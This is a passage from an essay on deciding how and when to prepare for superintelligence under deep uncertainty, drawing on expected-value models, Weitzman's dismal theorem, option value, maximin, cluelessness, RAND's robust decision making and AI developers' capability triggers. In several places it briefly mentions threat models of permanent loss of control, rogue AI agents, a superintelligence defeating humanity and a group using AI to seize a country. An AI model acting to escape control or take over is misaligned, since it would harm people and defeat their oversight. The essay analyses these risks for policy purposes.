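Suppose superintelligence is equally likely to arrive at any time from 2 to 30 years from now, and preparation takes 8 years. If people start today, they will be late if it arrives before year 8, and the chance of that is 6/28, or 21%. If they start in 5 years, they won't finish until year 13, and the chance of being late rises to 11/28, or 39%.

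If everyone knew that superintelligence would arrive in year 16, the middle of the range, they could wait 8 years and still finish preparing on time. In this example, not knowing the arrival date is therefore a reason to start now.

The calculation assumes that preparation takes equally long whenever it starts. But later researchers may work faster, because they will have better tools and can study systems closer to the dangerous ones. If waiting 5 years cut the work from 8 years to 4, the chance of being late would be 25%, slightly worse than starting today. If it cut the work to 2 years, the chance would be 18%, and waiting would be better.

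In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan builds a model around a similar unknown, the productivity of safety research. In the model, a company's AI would take 18 months to go from automating programming to outperforming top experts at nearly every mental task. A regulator caps the monthly risk that people permanently lose control of AI. It also allows at most 12 months of delay, so that a rival cannot catch up.

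In Gan's scenario, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. Even if the company puts all its computing power into safety research, it needs 2.9 months to halve the danger. A 57-fold reduction takes nearly six halvings, or about 17 months. The project can last no more than 30 months, so if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the cap and the deadline.

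Gan also tests a plan in which the company delays development to do safety research first, then follows the original schedule. At the lowest productivity for which the plan works, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% if the company develops at full speed with Gan's assumed productivity. Under the plan, customers lose 13% of the value of the company's services over five years.

These inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. But the model shows why early work could be valuable. The company starts with no safety knowledge, so each time researchers halved the danger beforehand, they would save it almost three months when time is short. This holds only if what they learn from today's systems still protects people from later ones.

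### A small chance of a large loss

Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would cut a $200 million loss by a tenth, saving $20 million. On expected value, it is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above 5%, since 5% of $20 million is $1 million. Someone who can only place the chance between 10% and 40% can take the precaution without settling on a number. If it cost only $100,000, the threshold would be 0.5%, and someone whose range was 1% to 30% could do the same.

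Unpredictability strengthens the case for the precaution only by making it hard to be confident that the chance is below 5%. The precaution would be equally worthwhile if everyone agreed that the chance was exactly 6%.

The economist Charles Jones makes a detailed calculation of this kind for AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the value that American government agencies place on preventing one death, about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per head. Jones also notes that during the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

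The right amount to spend also depends on how much safety money can buy. Jones made these assumptions:

| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of that risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Part of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of preventing one death | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
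| Years until the danger arises | 10 | 5 to 20 |

With the baseline assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the best share falls to 8.3%. These results give no weight to future generations. Counting one more generation, the same size as the present one, raises the best share in the baseline case to 29.5%.

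Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each assumption at random from its range. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations but zero in 33% of them, mostly when the risk was low and spending was ineffective.

The average is about half the baseline result, although the baseline figures lie at or near the middle of most of the ranges. Adding uncertainty to this model therefore lowered the typical recommendation. The 8.1% isn't quite what a government should spend if it doesn't know the true figures, because each simulation finds the best policy for someone who does.

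Disagreement about the risk can also change the model's result. By Jones's approximation, spending nothing is best if the chance of extinction over the coming decade is below about a third of 1% and the other baseline figures are right. The median expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2100, which is about 0.4% a decade if spread evenly, just enough to justify some spending. The median superforecaster's 0.38% is about 0.05% a decade, which is far too low. But somebody who expects superintelligence within ten years would put most of the danger in that decade, and then even 0.38% would be just enough.

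The weakest assumption is about how effective the spending would be. Nobody has evidence that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, or even a tenth of it, and the recommendation no longer holds if the money achieves very little.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that ignorance about extreme outcomes can outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit calculation. His main example was global warming, but he listed "runaway computer systems" among the dangers that might be comparable.

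His argument is about the tail of a probability distribution, meaning the chances of its most extreme outcomes. Suppose there is a one in 10 chance of losing 10, a one in 100 chance of losing 100, a one in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. If the chances of the same losses are instead one in 100, one in 10,000, one in a million, and so on, the possibilities add 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, and so on, and the total never exceeds 0.12. The first tail is heavy because the probabilities shrink slowly as the losses grow.

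Weitzman showed that ignorance can make a tail heavy. If outcomes follow a bell curve and you know its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, the chance of an outcome more than five standard deviations below the average is about one in 3.5 million. If you know the average but have to estimate the standard deviation from three past observations, the chance of an outcome more than five estimated standard deviations below the average is about one in 130, because the true spread may be much larger than your estimate. With ten observations, it is about one in 3,700. More observations make the extreme tail thinner, but it stays heavier than it would be if you knew the true spread.

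The "dismal theorem" combines this kind of tail with the assumption that losing a dollar hurts people more the poorer they are, without limit as their consumption approaches zero. As disasters get worse, their harm then grows faster than their probability shrinks, so the amount people should give up today to secure one more unit of future consumption becomes infinite.

Weitzman did not think anyone should spend an infinite amount, so he put a floor under consumption, based on how much people value survival. He found that the amount worth spending depended heavily on that value. In one example, with a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, people should be willing to give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid it if survival is worth 1,000 times present consumption, but only 33% if survival is worth 100 times, roughly the usual figure for one person's life. Nobody knows which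 value is right for a whole civilisation.

William Nordhaus, an economist known for his models of climate change, first replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) and expanded his objections in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). He pointed out that the theorem depends on both a heavy tail and harm that grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second assumption implies, absurdly, that people should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were one in 10^20, or far smaller.

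Nordhaus also looked for evidence about the tail. He inferred from ancient ice that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C. He then examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and found that the largest were too rare to meet the theorem's conditions unless people dislike risk more than economists normally observe.

For a singularity, his most important objection is that the theorem doesn't establish what to do about an infinite expected loss. If no available measure could stop the worst asteroids, the chance of their impact shouldn't affect how much people spend.

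Weitzman answered the first critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), writing that he cared more about the simple ideas behind the theorem than about its mathematics, and that the standard calculations also depended on arbitrary choices. For example, his 2008 paper compares two formulas for the damage from warming. When both are set to a 3% loss of consumption at 3°C, both estimate that about 92% of consumption remains at 5°C. But at 30°C one estimates 24% and the other 5%, and nobody has data on warming that extreme to show which is more accurate.

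Nordhaus's evidence against the theorem has no counterpart for superintelligence. We have no record of earlier encounters with one comparable to the climate record in ice cores, and we can learn very little about extinction from past recessions. But his objection about policy is stronger here than it was for the climate, because climate scientists agree that cutting emissions reduces warming, while AI researchers disagree about which measures would make a superintelligence safer.

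### Waiting to find out more

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, showed that irreversible decisions should be treated differently from reversible ones. Claude Henry, also an economist, showed the same thing separately that year. A government that leaves a valley alone can still flood it for a dam next year, but it can't get the valley back after flooding it. If the government expects to learn how much the valley is worth, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, known as option value.

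Suppose a company can release a new AI system that has an 80% chance of being safe and producing a gain of 30, and a 20% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 100. Releasing it now is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100, or 4 on average. If the company waits a year, the gain falls to 25, but the company finds out whether the system is safe. Releasing the system only if it is safe is then worth 0.8 × 25, or 20 on average.

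If the year's tests reveal nothing, a later release is worth 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 100, which is zero, and the company should have gone ahead. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, likewise says in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that uncertainty and irreversibility change the decision only if people also have a chance to learn.

People can learn about a technology by waiting or by using it, but using it may do the irreversible damage they want to avoid. Koh and Sanguanmoo model both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026). They propose a cap on how far a company can scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. They prove that, in their model, no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately knows and however much its interests differ from everyone else's within the limits they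 set. A real regulator would also need to be able to enforce the cap.

Option value can also be a reason to delay precautions, because people can't always recover what they spend on them. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 and would save 30, but only if superintelligence takes a particular form, which is 50% likely. Building it now has an expected value of 0.5 × 30 − 10, or 5. If people will know in a year whether they need it, waiting has an expected value of 0.5 × (30 − 10), or 10. Waiting is therefore better unless, if superintelligence does take that form, the danger has more than a 50% chance of arriving before they can build the safeguard.

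Weitzman described the same difficulty in climate policy. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time, but money spent on clean technology can't be recovered if the technology proves unnecessary.

People can make a small investment to learn more, rather than committing fully or doing nothing. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of companies deciding whether to adopt AI, compares immediate deployment with waiting and with a limited pilot. A pilot is valuable only if it improves what the company can do when it commits. Governments could similarly pay for a trial of a safeguard before deciding whether to require it everywhere, and they would be ready sooner if the danger came early.

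Waiting to release a superintelligence could also lead to more deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom compares launching one to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence might cure ageing. If people now have an average of 40 years left and a successful launch would give them 1,400, an immediate launch would increase their life expectancy even if it had a 96% chance of killing everyone.

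Bostrom then asks how long to wait for AI to become safer. Unless the risk is very high and safety improves slowly, the best delay is usually less than ten years. The best delay is longest when safety improves fairly slowly, because each extra year of waiting then keeps bringing a small benefit.

A rough calculation shows why. If people with a life expectancy of 40 years have a 2.5% chance of dying each year, and research reduces the risk from AI by a tenth each year, then at a risk of 20%, another year's work raises the chance of surviving the launch from 80% to 82%. This relative gain of 2.5% just offsets the deaths during that year. So if the risk starts at 50%, people should wait about nine years for it to fall to 20%, and if it starts at 25%, they should wait about two.

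Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, and his figure of 1,400 years is speculative. Anyone who also cares about future generations will want to wait longer. But he argues against delaying the launch, not against preparing for it. If early research lowers the starting risk from 50% to 25%, people can launch more than six years sooner. Even someone who shares Cowen's preference for going ahead therefore has a reason to fund that research.

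### Planning for the worst case

People can sometimes make a decision without knowing the probabilities. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. It is worth adopting because even the lowest possible benefit exceeds the cost.

Most choices about superintelligence aren't so easy, and some people turn to the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein repeats an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Under option A, you either receive $100 or are shot. Under option B, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, you would choose B, which seems right. But if you knew that A was almost certain to pay $100 and B was almost certain to end with the slap, you might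 prefer A. The rule is most appealing when you can't estimate the chances at all.

The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made sense when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about gaining more than the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. Gardiner used these three conditions to defend a limited form of the precautionary principle, and added that the threat must be realistic.

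The condition about gains is the doubtful one for a singularity, because most people would care a great deal about gains such as a cure for cancer. Maximin is therefore a poor argument for banning superintelligence permanently. It is a better argument for precautions that require people to give up very little.

Sunstein, who has criticised precaution for decades, objected in *The Paralyzing Principle* that "risks are on all sides", so strict precaution forbids doing nothing as well as acting. With AI, it would forbid both building a system that might be dangerous and forgoing one that might help stop the next plague. The maximin rule, which picks the option with the least bad worst outcome, has a similar problem. If humanity could die out either because it built a superintelligence or because it lacked one, both options have the same worst outcome, and maximin can't choose between them.

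He did not reject precaution altogether. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he supported precautions against catastrophes, partly because politicians tend to put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later. In *Maximin* (2020), he called the maximin rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulators, but listed four situations in which it is attractive:

- The worst outcome is very bad and fairly likely.
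- It is very unlikely, but so bad that preventing it is still worth the cost.
- The tail is heavy, so that a very bad outcome is more likely than a merely bad one.
- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

In the first two situations, maximin gives the same answer as an ordinary cost-benefit calculation. It could make a difference in the other two, which most resemble a singularity. But Sunstein warns that even there the rule becomes problematic if a precaution is very expensive, sacrifices enormous benefits or creates uncertain dangers of its own. In his 2024 essay, he considers this problem for AI but doesn't solve it, and he calls the essay's conclusion a "mildly desperate" request for help from decision theorists.

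### Could a tiny chance justify anything?

Critics object that, by this reasoning, even a tiny chance of a large enough loss can justify any expense. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens to kill a huge number of people by magic if you refuse. You don't believe the threat, but if the number is large enough, multiplying it by any probability above zero still gives an expected loss that seems to justify paying.

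This is less of a problem if we count only people who are alive. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance that all 340 million Americans die is worth $10 to each of them, or $3.4 billion in total. A one-in-a-trillion reduction is worth only $3,400. But if we also count 10^16 people who might live in the future, and value their lives at the same rate, the same reduction is worth about $100 billion.

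So the objection is strongest against people who count vast numbers of future lives. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, accept that counting this way implies people should reduce the risk "even at extreme cost to the present generation", and conclude that democratic governments can't base their policies on it. They argue that governments don't need it, because standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. Jones's baseline likewise counts only living people, and in his model the best amount to spend drops to zero when the risk is small enough.

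Defenders of early preparation can also reply that the estimates of AI risk aren't tiny. Even the median superforecaster's 0.38% is larger than a typical household's chance of a fire in any one year, and most homeowners insure against fire. But a precaution is worth only as much as the change it makes, so the size of the risk alone doesn't show whether early preparation is worthwhile. If the risk is 1% and a research project has a one in 10,000 chance of eliminating it, the project lowers the risk by one in a million.

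A one in 10,000 chance of success is still worth $3.4 billion to Americans, so a small effect doesn't make the project worthless. But nobody can tell that chance from one in 10 billion, which would make the project worth $3,400. Forecasters have no track record on such questions, and people who want funding have an incentive to choose the higher probability.

Some people would rather ignore every probability below a certain level. This lets them refuse the mugger, but they may also overlook a real danger by dividing it into pieces. Someone who ignores anything less likely than one in 100,000 will dismiss each of 1,000 separate one-in-a-million threats, although together they have about a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. Weitzman similarly complained that economists cut off the tail at arbitrary points.

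### Not knowing what would help

The precautions in these examples either help or do nothing, but real ones can backfire. Research meant to make AI safer may also make it more capable, and so make the danger arrive sooner. Strict rules in one country may let a less careful country take the lead.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster, and a precaution that costs 1 will reduce the loss by 20 if it works and increase it by 20 if it backfires. If you are 60% sure it will work, its expected benefit is 0.1 × (0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20) = 0.4, which is less than its cost. You have to be more than 75% sure for the expected benefit to exceed the cost.

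If you have no idea whether a precaution will help or harm, and treat the two as equally likely, its expected benefit is zero. A larger potential disaster doesn't change that, because it raises the harm from backfiring as much as the benefit from succeeding. Bostrom's 1998 objection to Vinge therefore applies to early preparation too. People who don't know when superintelligence will arrive or how much damage it might do can have good reasons to start preparing now, but only if they know enough about it to tell which precautions are likely to help.

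## What can be prepared for when the effects cannot be foreseen?

Bostrom objected in 1998 to the claim that the aftermath of a singularity is unknowable, because people who can know nothing about it have no reason to try to steer it. His objection also means that anyone who wants people to prepare for the aftermath has to accept that they can know something about it.

Philosophers have found a similar problem in ordinary actions, which they call cluelessness.

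### Clueless about almost everything

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman considered someone in the distant past sparing a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. He argued that even minor actions can have vast effects that nobody can trace, because they change who is born. If you help an old lady across the road, you delay a few other people by seconds. One of them conceives a child slightly later, so a different sperm fertilises the egg, and a different person is born who affects further births. Lenman called the effects we can foresee "a drop in the ocean" by comparison.

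Lenman concluded that consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, can't guide anyone. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* includes one reply, that saving a life matters just as much even if other lives are also at stake. That is true, but it doesn't show that foreseeable effects should decide what we do.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves gave a more complete answer in *Cluelessness* (2016). She first rejected two easy reasons for ignoring unforeseeable effects, that they fade over time and that the good and bad ones cancel out. An action's effects persist because it changes the identities of more people in each generation. And if an action has 10,000 independent later effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, their total will be about 80 away from zero on average, which could easily outweigh a foreseeable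 benefit of 5.

We can therefore hardly ever be much more than 50% confident that one action will turn out better than another. But Greaves argues that we can still say which is better in expectation. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is a matching story in which not helping her does. Greaves thinks it is reasonable to treat two such stories as equally likely, although the principle of indifference fails as a general rule. The unforeseeable effects then favour neither action, so the action with the foreseeable benefit of 5 is better in expectation.

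If the aftermath of a singularity were unknowable in this way, people could ignore it and base their choices on the effects they can foresee. They would then have reason to make only those preparations that are useful before a singularity, or if none happens.

However, decisions about AI are rarely so symmetrical. Greaves calls a case "complex" if we have some reasons to expect one action to have better long-run effects, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments for and against a larger one. A strict AI safety law in one country seems complex too, because the ways it might help don't mirror the ways it might backfire.

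In a complex case, even a slight imbalance in the odds can reverse the decision. Suppose a preparation brings a benefit of 5 before the singularity and then makes the aftermath either better or worse by 1,000. On average, the preparation is worth 5 if the two outcomes are equally likely, nothing if the chance of improvement is 49.75%, and −15 if it is 49%. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within a quarter of a percentage point.

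Philosophers disagree about what to do when effects cannot be foreseen. Greaves considers representing complex cluelessness with imprecise credences, which are ranges of probabilities instead of single values. On the most permissive rule she discusses, you may choose any option unless another is better on every probability in your range. This would usually permit either preparing or waiting. In *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), Mogensen examines a rule of this kind. He concludes that we have no compelling theory of choice that gives due weight to both the far future and our uncertainty while still supporting the causes that effective altruists usually favour. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their money and time.

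By contrast, *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023) treats cluelessness as a matter of fragile credences, which are single probabilities that new evidence could easily change. On this account, somebody who thinks a safety law is 55% likely to help has a reason to support it and a strong reason to look for more evidence. This description seems more useful to me for a government, which has to decide anyway, but it doesn't make the 55% any more reliable.

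Another reply, from Burch-Brown (2014) in *Clues for Consequentialists*, is that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if we can't trace the effects of any one action. But a singularity might change the conditions that made those patterns work. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, suggest setting aside the effects about which we are clueless and basing decisions on the rest, which tends to favour helping people soon. The main objection they discuss is that this method can rank options in a circle, so that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

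*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. But if cluelessness is everywhere, it is no special reason to wait, because waiting also has unforeseeable effects. Greaves points out that governments face the same difficulty when they decide whether to go to war or raise taxes, as does anyone choosing a job. Most people still manage to make such decisions.

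### Vinge's reason for speculating

Vinge called speculation about superhumans "a matter of life and death" only for a gradual transition. People can use such guesses only if they have time to act on them. He hoped for a slow transition, which he called "ever so much safer", but expected a very fast one.

Preparing for the less likely case can make sense if that is where preparation helps. If there is an 80% chance that the change will be too fast for preparations to matter, they are worth only a fifth of what they would be worth if a slow transition were certain, but that may still be more than they cost.

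Vinge preferred a set of scenarios to a single forecast. He admitted that the scenarios were inconsistent with one another, but thought they could suggest "symptoms to watch for and safest strategies". The science fiction writer David Brin had offered him three: people achieve some form of singularity, they destroy themselves, or they retreat into a more traditional society that discourages dangerous exploration. Mitchell Porter proposed listing the main uncertainties and combining them into a grid. Vinge saw advantages in using only three or four scenarios and a few wild cards, but he found the grid attractive for the singularity. A grid soon becomes too large to manage by hand, since ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 combinations.

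The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, now uses scenarios to rehearse decisions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, a simulated national security adviser leads participants through a crisis, such as economic disruption, rogue AI agents or an international flashpoint. Rich Girven describes the goal of these two-hour sessions as "not prediction but preparedness". Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential* that each crisis is also a signpost on a possible path to a world transformed by AI.

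A government may learn from a crisis exercise that nobody knows who has the authority to shut down a data centre, which is useful to know even if the rehearsed crisis never happens. But the organisers can only rehearse crises that somebody has thought of, and their choice of a few scenarios can look arbitrary.

### Robust decision making

RAND researchers developed robust decision making partly to deal with that problem. The method grew out of an argument about computer models of war. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the conflict. The modellers declined, saying their models were for "insight". The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model that nobody trusted to predict.

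The answer that eventually emerged was to use the models to test plans. Analysts run a proposed plan through a model under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions, to find out when the plan fails. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe how RAND did this for a water supplier in Southern California:

1. **Set out the decision.** Managers and local people agreed on goals, options and uncertainties. The supplier's 2005 plan relied on using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and it ignored climate change.
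2. **Run many cases.** Analysts tested the plan in 200 possible futures up to 2030. They counted it as a failure if its cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the best estimate. It failed in about 120 of them.
3. **Find what the failures have in common.** The plan got into trouble when three things happened together: rain and snow fell by at least 10%, the amount soaking into the ground fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.
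4. **Compare remedies.** If the supplier checked every five years whether the gap between projected supply and demand had passed a set size, and acted if it had, the number of failures fell to about 30. With more recycling and more water stored for dry years, it fell to 25.

The supplier chose the last of these plans. If nobody had been satisfied, they could have gone back to the first step with new options.

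The 120 failures show which conditions the supplier should worry about. They don't mean the plan had a 60% chance of failing, because nobody had estimated how likely each future was. According to Lempert and colleagues, even customers who doubted climate change supported the new plan. People can therefore sometimes agree on what to do without agreeing on a forecast.

The same researchers also examined federal terrorism insurance, which Congress was deciding whether to renew in 2007. Two government agencies had concluded that the programme would cost taxpayers money. Their conclusion depended on the assumption that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack, which many people found unrealistic. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that the programme would save taxpayers money under a wide range of them.

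Robust decision making reduces the need for forecasts, but it still requires a model of how actions lead to outcomes. The water supplier's analysts knew how rain becomes groundwater, and nobody has comparable knowledge about superintelligence. In an early use of the method, published in 2000, David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared climate policies in 1,611 simulated futures, in which emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. But they assumed that new technologies would never spread faster than the fastest ones had in the past. That was sensible for new sources of energy, but many people expect a singularity to change how fast technologies can spread.

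Running a model more times doesn't solve the problem of unawareness, because no number of runs will show outcomes that the model can't represent. In *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, the philosopher Helgeson (2018) points out that such methods also help earlier, when people are working out their goals and options. This may be their most useful contribution to preparing for a singularity.

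### Deciding now what would change your mind

The water supplier's most effective change was to decide in advance which observation it would act on. AI developers have similarly committed to strengthening their safeguards once a system reaches a certain level of ability, so they don't have to forecast when that will happen.

In May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against theft and against misuse for making weapons. The company's policy required these protections for any model that could substantially help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that its own model could already do this, but it added the protections because it could no longer rule it out.

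A trigger works only if people have enough time to respond after it. Suppose AI needs 12 months to get from the trigger to a dangerous level, the developer tests for the trigger every three months, and building the safeguards takes six. At worst, the safeguards will be ready nine months after the AI passes the trigger, with three months to spare. If AI speeds up research so much that the same progress takes six months, the safeguards could be three months late. Anyone who sets a trigger is therefore relying on a forecast of how fast AI will improve.

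The developer also has to keep its promise. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The exception is understandable, since a company that stops alone may achieve little, but it makes the commitment depend on what competitors do.

A trigger also covers only the abilities that somebody thought to test for. General resilience, the capacity to withstand many kinds of harm and recover from them, is meant to help against harms that nobody anticipated as well. Spare hospital beds are useful in an epidemic whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory, and good backups help after a fire as well as a cyberattack.

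### A table of losses

A simplified example shows what each approach requires people to know. A government can wait, pay for a specific measure against a harm it foresees, or build general capacity to cope with emergencies. The table gives its total loss in each case, including the cost of the policy.

| Policy | No singularity | Singularity with a foreseen kind of harm | Singularity with an unforeseen kind of harm |
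|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Specific measure | 5 | 15 | 105 |
| General capacity | 8 | 50 | 60 |

The specific measure costs 5 and cuts the foreseen harm from 100 to 10, but it does not reduce an unforeseen harm. General capacity costs 8 and cuts either harm by about half.

A government that doesn't want to use probabilities could follow minimax regret, a rule that picks the option whose worst shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. The best possible results in the three columns are 0, 15 and 60. Subtracting them gives the shortfall, or regret, for each policy:

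| Policy | No singularity | Foreseen harm | Unforeseen harm | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wait | 0 | 85 | 40 | 85 |
| Specific measure | 5 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| General capacity | 8 | 35 | 0 | 35 |

Under minimax regret, the government would build general capacity. But if it has probabilities and wants the lowest expected loss, the best policy depends on them:

| Chances of no singularity, foreseen harm and unforeseen harm | Wait | Specific measure | General capacity |
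|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90%, 5%, 5% | **10** | 10.5 | 12.7 |
| 70%, 15%, 15% | 30 | **21.5** | 22.1 |
| 70%, 14%, 16% | 30 | 22.4 | **22.2** |

Moving one percentage point from foreseen to unforeseen harm makes general capacity the best choice instead of the specific measure. In the first row, waiting is best because a singularity is unlikely. Someone who follows minimax regret ignores these differences in probability and would choose general capacity even if the chance of a singularity were one in a billion.

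Minimax regret also depends on forecasts, because the losses in the table are forecasts. The least reliable is the 60, which is correct only if general capacity would cut a harm nobody has described from 100 to 52. If it cut that harm only to 90, the loss would be 98. The largest regret would then be 7 for the specific measure and still 35 for general capacity, so the rule would favour the specific measure.

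People who use robust decision making often count the futures in which a plan's regret stays small. If "small" means 10 or less, the specific measure and general capacity each pass in two of the three columns. But splitting foreseen harm into two columns would put the specific measure ahead, and splitting unforeseen harm would do the same for general capacity. The count depends on how the futures are divided, which is the same problem that defeats the principle of indifference.

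### Which problems can't wait?

Some people think the government in this example should concentrate on making sure that superintelligence does what people intend. They argue that if this fails, nothing else will matter, and if it succeeds, the superintelligence can solve the remaining problems, including the ones nobody foresaw. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse answer this argument in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They agree that some work can wait, such as searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it much faster.

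But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that other problems will arrive before superintelligence can help. A small group might use less advanced AI to take over a country, and would then control the superintelligence that was supposed to restore the balance of power. Some opportunities will also disappear early. Countries are already setting rules for autonomous weapons, and they expected major agreements on the use of space by about 2027. New institutions can take years to negotiate, and AI may not speed that up much.

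Some agreements are possible only while the outcome is unknown. For example, the United States and China could agree that whichever first builds superintelligence will leave the other a share of the resulting power and resources. Suppose each has an even chance of winning and values a share of the total at the square root of that share. Without an agreement, the expected value for each is 0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √0, or 0.5. With an agreement that leaves the loser 20%, it rises to 0.5 × √0.8 + 0.5 × √0.2, or about 0.67, so both countries gain by signing. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share, because keeping everything is worth 1 to it and keeping 80% is worth √0.8, or about 0.89.

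Unpredictability makes preparing by international treaty possible as well as useful. But the treaty would have to bind a country with a superintelligence, and someone has to predict whether any treaty could do that.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also accept that many of the problems will be unforeseen. They imagine a century of intellectual progress squeezed into the decade from 1925 to 1935, and doubt that even someone trying hard could have foreseen many of the resulting challenges. They therefore favour improving decision-making in general, for example by letting civil servants who do sensitive work use the best AI models and training them to do so. They also suggest agreeing on a trigger that would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers, because otherwise each advance might look too modest to cause alarm.

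Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend general preparation, but for nearly the opposite reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society over decades, much as electricity did, and they doubt that superintelligence is a useful concept. They want resilience to be the main approach to catastrophic risks. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few actors, partly because a single failure could then do great damage. They would rather strengthen defences outside the AI system, such as email providers' filters, which can block fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them.

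In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and to keep as many long-term options open as possible. Their advice depends on their forecast. Resilience is a good strategy if harms arrive slowly enough for people to recover and learn from them. It is a much worse one if a superintelligence could defeat humanity in a single attempt, because nobody would be left to recover. They propose neither winning the race to advanced AI nor slowing it down, which might appeal to people on both sides. But if racing and slowing down carry very different risks, a government that declines to choose still has to estimate them.

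The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, written by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a risk may appear too suddenly for them to respond. The report doesn't recommend policies, but it discusses two ways to ease the dilemma. Governments can use early warnings that trigger specific safeguards, or they can require developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. Under the second approach, a lack of evidence delays the release rather than the safeguards, but someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

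Governments can rely less on such judgements if a preparation is also useful in ordinary times. Suppose the general capacity in the table also saves 10 in every column, because it helps with floods, epidemics and common cyberattacks. Its losses become −2, 40 and 50, so it is better than waiting in all three columns. A government could then choose it over waiting without estimating the probability of a singularity, although it would still need that estimate to compare it with the specific measure. It would also need to forecast the savings in ordinary emergencies, but it could check that forecast against long records of floods and epidemics.
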